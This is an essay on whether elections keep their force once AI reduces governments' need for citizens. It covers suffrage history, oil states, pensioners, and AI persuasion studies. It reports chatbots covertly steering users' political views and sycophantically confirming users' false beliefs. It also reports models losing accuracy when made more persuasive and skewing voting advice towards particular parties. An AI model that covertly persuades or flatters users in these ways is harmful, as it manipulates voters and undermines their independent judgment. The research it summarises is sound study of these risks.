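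Acemoglu and Robinson argue that frightened elites gave away votes rather than money because nobody had reason to believe the rich would keep sharing their wealth once the danger had passed. The poor can threaten a revolution only now and then, for example during a depression or after a lost war, but if they have the vote, they can set taxes in quiet years too.

Suppose the poor could get 10 a year from the rich, and value next year's money at 0.9 of this year's. If they get it every year, it is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9), or 100. If the rich pay only in years when a revolution threatens, and q is the chance of such a threat in any later year, it is worth

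10 + 0.9 × q × 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 + 90q

If a threat comes one year in ten, the money is worth 19 to the poor. If a revolution would be worth 50 to them, they will turn the money down, and the rich have to offer the vote. But if threats come in more than about 44% of years, the rich can buy peace each time and keep their power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this is why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, got a welfare state decades before it got full democracy.

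Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that nobody can take the vote back, so it leaves out the possibility that matters most for AI. If the rich could withdraw the vote once the threat of revolution had passed, it would be worth no more than their promise. They argue that it is hard to exclude people once political parties have formed, but they also describe how the French government took the vote away from 2.8 million men in 1850, soon after a revolution had brought in universal male suffrage.

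Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested the argument about revolution on European countries between 1820 and 1938. They couldn't measure governments' fear of revolution directly, so they counted revolutions in other countries, because news of these could alarm a government even when little had changed at home. One extra revolution elsewhere in Europe was associated with a 75% increase in the odds of suffrage reform, which would turn a 10% chance into about 16%. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* adds that the link was stronger between countries that were close geographically or linguistically. An unmeasured cause could explain the pattern, but Aidt and Jensen estimate that its effect would have to be at least 2.5 times that of everything they measured.

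Elites could also respond with force. In Aidt and Jensen's model, they prefer to extend the vote if

cost of repression > yearly loss under democracy / (1 − d)

where d is again the discount on next year. If democracy would cost each rich person 2 a year and d is 0.9, the right side is 20. They will give way if repression would cost them 30, but not if automated police and surveillance reduce that to 10. This supports Duvenaud's fears about people who don't yet have the vote, and it applies most directly to the citizens of today's dictatorships.

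Women's suffrage is an exception. British suffragettes bombed railway stations and the politician David Lloyd George's house, but they never seriously threatened a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson think women won the vote mostly because attitudes had changed, and because giving it to them wasn't likely to move much money from rich to poor. So people with little leverage can win the vote when those in power have little to lose by granting it. This offers limited reassurance if most people lose their wages to AI, because elections would then be largely about how much money to take from AI's owners.

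### Soldiers and taxpayers

Duvenaud's story about Prussian schools suggests that rulers treated people better when they needed them as soldiers. *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, summarises a paper by Alesina, Reich and Riboni that makes a similar argument. From the late eighteenth century, as states replaced mercenaries with conscripts, elites began to take less for themselves and provide more public goods so that people would accept having to fight.

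The need for huge armies lasted only about a century. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) covers thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Before railways, a large army had to live off the land. From 1859, trains could supply armies of millions. From about 1970, guided missiles made such armies less useful, and the great powers reduced them.

In 1971, the United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18, largely because people argued that anyone old enough to be sent to Vietnam was old enough to vote. It stopped drafting men two years later, and 18-year-olds still have the vote some fifty years on. This is limited evidence that the vote does not depend on military need for its force, because young people lost only one source of leverage when the draft ended. The government still wanted their taxes and still needed volunteers. Military need also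 did not always come before wider voting rights. Britain passed all three of its major nineteenth-century reform acts without conscription, which it introduced in 1916.

The sociologist Charles Tilly emphasised money as well as soldiers. He argued that European rulers needed more and more money for their wars, and that their subjects resisted paying until they got something in return, such as a say in government. Some historians object that rulers often simply forced people to pay.

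Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* tested a modern version of Tilly's argument in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The provincial government had never seriously tried to collect property tax from ordinary residents. In 2016, it picked some of the city's 356 neighbourhoods at random and sent collectors door to door to register each property and ask for the tax on the spot. In the other neighbourhoods, owners were still supposed to pay at the tax ministry, and almost nobody did.

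The campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1% to 11.6%. It also made residents about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, a 31% increase. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in travel and time, so participants had more than a casual interest.

People whom tax collectors had registered were more likely to take part, but those who paid were no more likely to do so than those who didn't. Weigel's preferred explanation is that residents were bargaining, since someone who hasn't paid yet can still withhold the money. One resident complained that the government was doing nothing about erosion in the neighbourhood, "so why should we pay?"

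The experiment gives some support to the fear that people will demand less from a government that no longer taxes them. A person living on a basic income can't threaten to withhold it, as a taxpayer can with taxes. But Weigel measured what residents asked for and didn't show that the government gave it. Introducing a tax in a city where the state barely functions may also differ greatly from abolishing one in a country where people have voted for generations.

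### Oil and dictatorships

Oil-rich rentier states are the usual comparison for governments that might one day live on AI. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those with more oil were less democratic, even after accounting for income, religion and how democratic they had been five years earlier. Ross estimated that a country whose fuel exports were worth 40% of its national income would score about 1.4 points lower on a ten-point democracy scale than a similar country with no fuel exports.

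Ross considers several explanations. People who pay little tax may demand less of their rulers, as they did in Kananga. Rulers can also spend oil money on patronage, on preventing independent groups from forming, or on soldiers and police. And a country that gets rich from oil may not develop the educated, specialised workforce that helps people organise. The tax explanation is the most disputed. Ross quotes the Middle East specialist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the region had provoked revolts but hadn't led people to demand democracy.

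However, Ross reports in a footnote that the effect of oil is no longer statistically significant when each country is compared with its own past. In 2011, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data back to 1800 and found no sign that oil made countries less democratic over time. They saw the expected pattern in only eight of 53 countries that relied on natural resources.

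Such studies can disagree because they make different comparisons. Suppose two dictatorships each score 20 out of 100 for democracy in 1970, and one then becomes rich from oil. By 2000, the oil state has risen to 30 and the other to 60. Anyone who compares the two countries in 2000 will conclude that oil lowered the score by 30 points. That is correct here, but if the oil state had started at 5 because of its colonial history, part of the gap would have had nothing to do with oil. Comparing the oil state only with its own past avoids this mistake but wrongly suggests that oil added 10 points. The best comparison is between the two countries' gains. The oil state gained 10 points and the other gained 40, so oil reduced the oil state's gain by 30.

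*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) argues that Haber and Menaldo made this second mistake when they studied countries one at a time. Haber and Menaldo's other tests compared countries but combined very different periods. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept much of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

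When Andersen and Ross reran Haber and Menaldo's model and let the effect of oil change around 1980, they found that oil had a clear negative effect on democracy after that date. Countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but after 1980 those without much oil did so more than twice as often. Lall later used statistical methods to fill in missing data and also supported their finding.

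The timing fits the idea that rulers become harder to remove when they receive the oil money themselves. But the effect is modest, as Andersen and Ross estimate that oil explains at most about 4.5% of the changes in democracy scores within the dictatorships it affects. In 2013, Ross wrote in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* that there was robust evidence that oil makes dictatorships last longer. This is still mostly evidence about gaining an effective vote rather than keeping one, because people in these dictatorships didn't already have one.

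Rulers who don't need their people's taxes can differ widely in how they treat them. The Intelligence Curse cites the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s and had similar resource income per person. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did. The Intelligence Curse argues that AI would help rulers spot such threats early and defeat them.

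### Oil and democracies

The evidence looks different for countries that are already democratic. Caselli and Tesei (2016), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, tracked the price of each country's main export, which most governments can't influence. When the price rose, democracies on average stayed as democratic as before. The most firmly established dictatorships hardly changed either, but less secure ones became harsher. In Kazakhstan, for example, the president imposed strict new rules on political parties in 2002, after the price of oil had doubled in three years. The number of legal parties fell from nineteen to eight within a year.

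Caselli and Tesei explain this with a model in which a ruler can spend resource income on staying in power, whether by buying votes or by shooting protesters. More income makes office more valuable and gives the ruler more to spend on keeping it. The mayor would face the same temptation if AI companies funded her city, because another term would be worth more to her and she could afford to tilt the election. The model predicts that small windfalls won't make such spending worthwhile in democracies.

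This is the best statistical evidence that voters can keep control of a government that has become less dependent on them, but it has two limits. A rise in the price of copper or oil changes a government's budget for a few years, but the government still needs workers, officials and soldiers. An average can also hide individual failures. Venezuela had been a democracy for forty years when Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998, and he concentrated power in his own hands while oil prices soared. In 2024, the electoral authority declared his successor, Nicolás Maduro, the winner of an election that the opposition's copies of the tally sheets showed he had lost badly. Oil production had collapsed by then, so abundant oil revenue can't be the whole explanation.

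Norway is the usual example of success. About 30% of the state's revenue comes from oil, and its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian. The Intelligence Curse stresses that Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service long before it found oil. It also cites a study that found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not.

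Norway's voters have kept control of the country's oil wealth, but their government still needs them. Most of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, including taxes on their work, and Norwegians staff its ministries, police and army, which drafts both women and men. Drago and Laine point to two further differences between oil and AI. Oil runs out, which gives a government a reason to develop its people's skills, and wells need workers, whereas AI might keep improving until it needs none.

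Oil can make democracy easier. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports a finding by the political scientist Thad Dunning that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. One possible reason is that a government with oil can pay for schools and hospitals without taxing the rich, who then have less to fear from elections. AI might not have this effect, because its profits would go to private owners and the government would have to tax them to get a share. Those owners would therefore have more to fear from voters than Latin American landowners did.

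### Voters who live on payments

Pensioners can have plenty of political power without working. In the 2020 American presidential election, about 76% of people aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51% of those under 25. Since 2011, British governments have promised to raise the state pension each year by the highest of wage growth, inflation or 2.5%, and they have kept the promise almost every year.

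Kulveit and colleagues worry that people who depend on the state for income will be easy to control. American pensioners are evidence against this. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Louise Campbell argues that state pensions helped turn older Americans from one of the least politically active age groups into the most active. The pensions gave them enough money and free time to take part in politics, and a reason to do so, since they had a benefit to defend.

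But the government still needs pensioners' working children, and nearly all workers hope to retire, so cutting pensions angers workers too. If nobody worked, pensioners would lose those allies. People living on government payments would make up almost the whole electorate, though, so a party that cut everybody's payments should do terribly. Voters' power would then depend entirely on whether the government held elections and obeyed the results.

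Voters in Alaska have had a say in a payment of this kind. The state has had no income tax since 1980 and has long relied on oil for much of its revenue. Every year since 1982, it has paid nearly all residents a dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 1999, officials asked voters whether the state could spend some of the fund's earnings on running the government, and about 83% said no. The vote wasn't binding, but politicians left the dividend alone for years.

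In 2016, after the oil price collapsed, Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend roughly in half, to $1,022. The 2018 race for governor was largely about that cut. Mike Dunleavy promised to pay the full dividend and repay what people had lost. Walker was far behind and dropped out before election day, and Dunleavy won with about 51% of the vote.

Alaskans had helped drive out a governor who cut their payment, as the sanctioning model predicts. But they didn't get the full dividend Dunleavy had promised. Paying it would have meant deep cuts to schools, the state university and health care, services that many of the same voters also wanted. Legislators refused, and the 2019 dividend was $1,606, about half of what the old formula would have given. In 2025, it was $1,000.

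This looks more like a normal argument over a limited budget than like a government ignoring people it no longer needs. It also suggests that voters can strongly defend a basic income without being able to set its size. Alaska is limited as a comparison mainly because its government can't stop holding elections. US courts and the federal government could intervene, and the country still depends on its people's work and taxes.

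### Who enforces the result

An election result matters only if the people with guns won't fight to overturn it. Soldiers have often decided whether rulers could ignore the public. In Germany in 1918, the old elite conceded full democracy while units of its army were in revolt. In Tunisia in 2011, the army wouldn't save President Ben Ali from mass protests, and he fled the country.

Protesters in Bahrain, a small oil-producing monarchy, tried the same thing a month later. Most Bahraini citizens are Shia Muslims, but the ruling family is Sunni and recruits its police and soldiers mainly from Sunnis, including many foreigners. Saudi Arabia sent about 1,000 soldiers to help the government, and the United Arab Emirates sent 500 police. These forces had few ties to the protesters, and the government crushed the protests. The main opposition party's members of parliament, who held 18 of the 40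 elected seats, resigned in protest, and a court dissolved the party in 2016.

Bahrain shows what could happen if robots replaced soldiers who might refuse to fire on their neighbours. But Bahrain was never a full democracy, and its government still had to find thousands of people willing to fire on citizens. A government with automated forces would not need those people, which is the strongest reason to think AI could threaten even an established democracy.

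The historical record therefore supports only part of Duvenaud's prediction. People without leverage have often struggled to win the vote, especially where rulers had the means to repress them. There is much less evidence that established democracies stop obeying voters they don't need, partly because no established democracy has ever stopped needing its voters. The closest test would be an established democracy that lived mainly on AI revenue and had automated its government offices, police and army. No such country exists yet, and the nearest case may be Kuwait.

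Kuwaitis pay no income tax, and fuel exports were worth 46% of national income in Ross's data from the 1990s. Foreigners, who can't vote, make up about two thirds of the population and do most of the work in private companies, much as AI might one day do everywhere. Most Kuwaitis with jobs work for the state. Kuwaitis have elected a parliament since 1963, and it has used its powers to question ministers and force some out. So for decades, Kuwaitis could influence their government by voting, even though it had little need of their taxes or their work in private business.

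But the emir appoints the government and can dissolve the parliament. In 1986, the emir dissolved it and didn't call a new election. After Iraq invaded in 1990, the exiled ruling family needed its citizens' loyalty and promised the opposition that it would restore the constitution. Kuwaitis elected a new parliament in 1992. In May 2024, when Kuwait faced no invasion, a later emir dissolved the parliament again and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

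Kuwaitis never had the power to vote out their ruler, so their experience can't settle what would happen in a country where voters have that power. Kuwait's experience fits Duvenaud's view better than Norway's does. Kuwaitis' votes had real force for years at a time, but whether they could vote depended on a ruler who needed them much more in 1990 than in 2024.

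## Can voters judge for themselves when AI informs and persuades them?

A government can obey every election result and still get poor guidance from voters if most of them got their opinions from the same source. In 1785, the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet worked out why independent judgment is valuable, a result now known as the jury theorem.

Suppose 1,001 people vote on which of two flood defences would work better, and each has a 55% chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time, because most of the mistakes cancel out. Now suppose they all follow one AI adviser that is right 80% of the time. Each voter is more likely to be right than before, but the majority is right only 80% of the time, because they all make the same mistakes.

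An adviser can decide a vote even when only a minority of voters follow it. If 100 of 1,001 voters follow the adviser and the rest judge for themselves, the majority is right about 87% of the time. With 200 followers, the adviser's choice wins almost every time, even when it is wrong. Having several advisers helps if they make different mistakes. If voters split evenly among three independent advisers, each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

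Real voters were never as independent as the theorem assumes, since they read the same newspapers and listen to the same parties. Many elections also have no right answer, because people want different things. If each voter were right only 45% of the time, the majority would nearly always be wrong, and a good adviser would greatly improve the result. But the theorem shows that AI could leave each voter better informed and still make elections less reliable, if it pushes many voters in the same direction.

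### How well AI persuades

Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, write that political advertising probably shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. They describe a Nature experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with an AI model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Support for the model's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. The effect reached double digits for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, about which fewer people probably had firm views.

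*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested what makes AI persuasive by having 19 models argue with almost 77,000 British adults about 707 political issues. Models told to offer facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

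In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, each person rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. Ordinary people moved their partners' ratings 4.7 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. For elite debaters, including four world champions, the effect was 8.3 points after they chose the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research. AI moved ratings 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

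Many of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place, but they still lost. They did as well as the AI only when it had to write messages as short as theirs and no faster. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation under that limit and about 37 without it.

People also couldn't tell when the AI was wrong. Participants were about as likely to feel that the AI had lied whether it made many false claims or few, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. This suggests that voters may not see through a misleading chatbot on their own.

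AI also persuaded people to give more money to charity. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

### Why elections may move much less

Participants in these experiments had agreed to a conversation, and few voters spend 15 minutes arguing with a chatbot about policy. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a situation closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered American voters to use it. After four weeks, they instructed one group's chatbot to argue quietly against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fit the conversation. Another group used the normal chatbot for all eight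 weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Velez and colleagues treated one survey question as a vote on a hypothetical ballot measure to pay everyone $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert argument moved the vote by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, though they detected a small effect on a broader measure of opinion. The single open conversation moved the vote by 21 points.

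One reason for the difference is that people in the covert group read little about basic income. Four in ten never saw it mentioned, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When the chatbot did mention it, it usually wrote only a few sentences. Users also rated this chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it, so a company that tried covert persuasion could lose customers.

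An argument's effect on an election depends on how many voters it reaches and how far it moves them. If one voter in 200 has an open conversation that moves votes by 21 points, the result moves by about 0.1 points. If a company secretly moves half of all voters by 1 point, the result moves by 0.5. That could decide a close race, since Donald Trump won Michigan in 2016 by about 0.2 points. Rival campaigns with persuasive chatbots may partly cancel each other out, but no rival would be arguing the other side inside a chatbot that a company had secretly instructed.

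The covert result is therefore less reassuring than it seems. But Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, and they expect smaller effects in a heated election. Even the effect of open persuasion by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. So a campaign would have to reach voters shortly before the election or keep talking to them.

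### When the chatbot simply agrees

A chatbot can also distort someone's judgment even when it isn't meant to persuade them. *Who's in Charge?*, which Duvenaud co-wrote, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. An AI model rated whether each conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgment, or lead to actions that didn't fit the user's values. According to Anthropic, the risk was severe in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgments, and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

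These are measures of risk. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief and acted on it appeared in about 5 conversations in 10,000, and signs that a user regretted or disowned an action appeared in about 2 in 10,000. Both figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never tell the chatbot.

The rate also varied widely by subject. About 6% of conversations about society and culture carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with close to zero for software development. Users rated the risky conversations more positively than usual. These conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the increase may partly reflect changes in who left feedback.

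False beliefs mostly arose because Claude enthusiastically confirmed what users already suspected. This is less dangerous for an election than one adviser that misleads everyone in the same way, since users start with different suspicions. But a voter whose chatbot keeps agreeing with them may be harder for others to correct. The study covers one company's product and didn't measure votes, so it can't show how often this happens in politics.

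### What rulers might do with cheap persuasion

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) presents a mathematical model of what a ruling group would do if it could change public opinion cheaply. The group needs majority support to carry out one of two policies, and it can pay to move opinion, though large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones. It doesn't know which policy it will want next year.

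Suppose a group can move public opinion by x percentage points at a cost of x²/10, and getting its preferred policy is worth 100 to it each year. The policy it wants now has 70% support, but there is an even chance that it will want the opposite next year. It would then have to spend 40 to move opinion by 20 points, to an even split, so its expected cost is 20. If it instead spends 10 now to reduce support to 60%, moving opinion the remaining 10 points next year would cost 10, or 5 on average, for an expected total of 15. The group therefore saves 5 on average by dividing a public that already agrees with it.

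A rival gives rulers a reason not to keep the public divided, because the rival could easily win over a divided public too. Suppose a rival who wants the opposite policy will take power next year and would pay up to 100 to get its way. That is enough to move opinion by about 32 points, so today's rulers may prefer to push support above 82%, where the rival can't afford to bring it below half. But if persuasion becomes four times cheaper, the rival can move opinion by 63 points, enough to overturn even unanimous support. In Kunievsky's simulations, very cheap persuasion pushes opinion back towards an even split.

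In Wlezien's thermostat model, the government responds to what the public wants, but Kunievsky's model lets the government change what the public wants. Majorities in Kunievsky's model still decide every policy, but they no longer do much to restrain anyone who can pay to persuade them. The model leaves out opponents who argue back at the same time and citizens who stop listening. It also assumes that persuasion can be bought at a known price, whereas Velez and colleagues found that covert persuasion achieved little and annoyed users.

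### Asking a chatbot how to vote

The main obstacle to persuading voters is getting them into a conversation, and voters who ask a chatbot for advice have already started one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* estimates from survey responses that 13% of eligible British voters used chatbots to find information relevant to their choice in the 2024 election.

Requests for a recommendation seem much rarer. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* found that politics made up about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude, and only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice. But someone may have hundreds of conversations a year, and a single one can decide their vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who wanted to stop a Republican from reaching the second round of the Los Angeles mayoral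 election. Claude told her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a city council member. The Republican lost, and both Bass and Raman advanced.

Good advice could help people who don't follow politics. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to recommend a party for each of 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election. They gave it only each person's views on taxes, immigration and climate change, and how much the person cared about each issue. For just over half, Gemini recommended a party closer to their views than the one they had chosen. For about 12%, it recommended a worse match, and for most of the rest it picked the party they had voted for. The match improved most for people with little interest in politics or little education.

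But Gemini also recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the sample. A simple formula based on experts' ratings of the parties recommended it to 19%, and about 15% had voted for it. Gemini recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5% for the formula. Voters may have had good reasons outside these three issues to reject the AfD, but those reasons can't explain why Gemini recommended it more often than the formula did, since both used the same answers. This is the problem that the jury theorem identifies. If everyone had followed Gemini's advice, most people's match would have improved, but millions of votes would also have moved towards one party.

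Using several chatbots may not solve this, because they can all favour the same party. *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) tested five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI during Japan's 2026 general election, using 36,300 requests from invented voters. When these voters expressed left-wing views, all five models strongly favoured the Japanese Communist Party, although other parties held the same positions on those issues. Opposing a change to the constitution raised the chance of a Communist recommendation by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

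Miyazaki and Hall trace this to which news sources the models could access. Major Japanese newspapers block AI companies' software from their websites, while the Communist Party leaves its newspaper open, and models often misclassified the party's paper as independent journalism. Four stronger models showed the same pattern after the election. Competing companies can therefore make the same mistake without intending to, and any party can try to exploit this by publishing more material for chatbots to find.

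Tests elsewhere found similar problems. Tech Policy Press reports that the Dutch data protection authority warned voters in 2025 not to use chatbots for voting advice, after popular ones heavily favoured two of 15 parties. Researchers at the University of Copenhagen (2026) found that all the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain Danish parties. ChatGPT and Gemini gave unstable answers when Liberties, a European civil liberties group, tested them before Hungary's 2026 election.

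Conventional online voting guides, which match people's answers to parties' positions, have weaknesses too. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research on the Swiss guide Smartvote in which small choices about the questions and scoring substantially changed its recommendations. But conventional guides usually publish their methods, so critics can find and debate such faults. A chatbot built on checked sources might combine some of the advantages of chatbots and conventional guides. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas. People who used such a guide were more likely to say they would vote and felt warmer towards the other party's supporters. They also considered it unbiased, though voters' trust is weak evidence of accuracy when people find false claims as convincing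 as true ones.

### Votes cast by delegates

Shareholders already leave much of their voting to others. A large fund manager holds shares in thousands of companies, and each company asks its shareholders to vote every year on directors, executive pay and other proposals. Few managers can study every proposal, so many buy recommendations from proxy advisers. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, dominate the business.

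Proxy advisers can move many shareholder votes at once. One of them, ISS, examined executive pay more closely at companies that fell on one side of a cutoff in its rules. In a 2016 study, Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen compared these companies with nearly identical ones on the other side. They estimated that a negative recommendation from ISS reduced shareholders' support for executive pay by about 25 percentage points, so many shareholders were following one firm's judgment when they voted.

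In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management business stopped using outside proxy advisers for votes at American companies and replaced them with its own AI system, Proxy IQ. The business manages over $4.5 trillion, according to ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform*. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and makes recommendations to fund managers. *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* (Torrenzano, 2026) calls the switch the first such move by a major asset manager. The switch came days after President Trump ordered federal agencies to investigate proxy advisers, so political pressure may have mattered as much as better technology.

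If every manager built its own system, shareholders might share fewer mistakes than they do when most of them listen to two firms. But if those systems run on the same few AI models, the shared mistakes could return and be harder for outsiders to see. Companies would also have a reason to word their proposals to suit the models, since Hall's experiments have shown that changing a few words can reverse an AI's advice.

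AI agents that vote for citizens would raise the same problem, and their average accuracy is a poor guide to how serious it would be. Suppose 55% of a large electorate supports a new tax, and everyone sends an agent that predicts their choice correctly 77% of the time, like the best model in Gudiño-Rosero's Brazilian experiment. If the agents are equally accurate for both sides, about 53% of them vote for the tax, and it still passes.

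The agents could instead be right for 67% of supporters and 89% of opponents. Their average accuracy would still be 77%, but only 42% of them would vote for the tax, and it would fail even though most voters support it. Such uneven accuracy is a realistic worry, since the Brazilian models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives.

Officials could count every vote correctly and still not discover an agent's mistaken vote. Voters would have to check how their agents had voted, but users of Habermolt, a website where agents deliberate for people who are away, rarely corrected what their agents had written.

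## Can elections correct decisions made by software?

Even when voters judge their government well, the government still has to act on their judgment. Software now handles many of the decisions that governments make about individuals. Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan each ran a program that helped officials wrongly treat thousands of people as debtors or cheats. The programs were crude by today's standards, but each was in use during an election, so they are a reasonable test of whether elections can correct automated mistakes.

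### Robodebt

Australia's welfare department had long compared the earnings people on benefits declared with what their employers told the tax office. If the figures differed a lot, an official checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016, removed most of these manual steps. It spread a person's earnings evenly over the period their employer had given, often a whole year, and demanded money back for any fortnight in which the average was too high, unless the person could show the average was wrong.

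Suppose a student earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the other half. Her $13,000 averages $500 a fortnight over the year. The system would calculate that she had $500 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when she had truthfully declared no income. The law based benefits on what people earned each fortnight, so an average couldn't prove a debt.

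Government lawyers had raised this problem in 2014. The proposal that went to Cabinet the following March didn't mention averaging, according to the Royal Commission overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). The government then unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million of it, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

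Within about three months of the full launch, the news was full of stories about debt collectors chasing people for money they didn't owe. Christian Porter, then social services minister, replied in the interview *Centrelink Debt* that only 276 complaints had come from 169,000 completed reviews. That didn't show mistakes were rare, because in the pilots only about 40% of people had made contact at all, and the department had deliberately left the responsible division's phone number off its letters.

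Other checks failed too. Officials misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the system and declared in April 2017 that it followed the law. Members of a tribunal kept overturning individual debts because averaging didn't prove that the person owed money. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income, and the tribunal made this easier by not publishing the rulings.

In May 2019, voters re-elected the government led by Scott Morrison, who had approved the scheme's development as a minister in 2015. The Museum of Australian Democracy's *Bill Shorten* lists the economy, healthcare and the environment as the main issues of that campaign. Six months after the election, and more than three years after the scheme's full launch, the government stopped relying on averaging alone. It did so because two women had challenged their debts in the Federal Court and its top legal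 adviser had told it the practice was wrong.

Voters had more influence over what happened next. Labor made Robodebt an issue in the 2022 election and promised a Royal Commission, as RMIT's *Establish a royal commission into 'Robodebt' by the end of 2022* notes. Labor won, and the inquiry released thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. The victims, who had settled for $112 million in 2021, used the documents to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared whether it was. They won up to $475 million more in a second settlement, which Justice Beach (2026) approved in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. Nobody can say how many votes Robodebt changed in 2022, but without the change of government, the victims would probably not have got those documents.

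### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents childcare benefits in advance and reclaimed the money if it later found a problem. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the risk classification model that the authority used from 2013 to score applications by how likely they were to contain mistakes. The model gave higher risk scores to people without Dutch citizenship. An official then checked the riskiest applications without knowing why they had scored so high. The authority applied the rules so strictly that parents could lose a whole year's benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid fee, and many owed tens of thousands of euros.

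The Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). But software was only part of the cause. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) reports that the authority ordered Chermaine Leysner in 2012 to repay benefits going back to 2008. The authority's risk model wasn't yet in use, so people must have made that decision without it.

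The lawyer Eva González Pérez began fighting for a group of parents after the authority stopped their benefits in 2014. The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept demanding answers while journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws uncovered documents. The highest administrative court backed the strict reading of the rules until October 2019. The cabinet resigned in January 2021 after a damning parliamentary report.

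Two months later, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the election with 34 of the 150 seats, one more than before, and Rutte stayed in office. Leijten's party fell from 14 seats to 9. The pandemic dominated the campaign, so the result doesn't show that voters approved of what had happened. Omtzigt received more than 340,000 personal votes, and a party he later founded won 20 seats in 2023. But the 2021 result gave politicians little reason to fear that voters would punish them for a scandal like this one.

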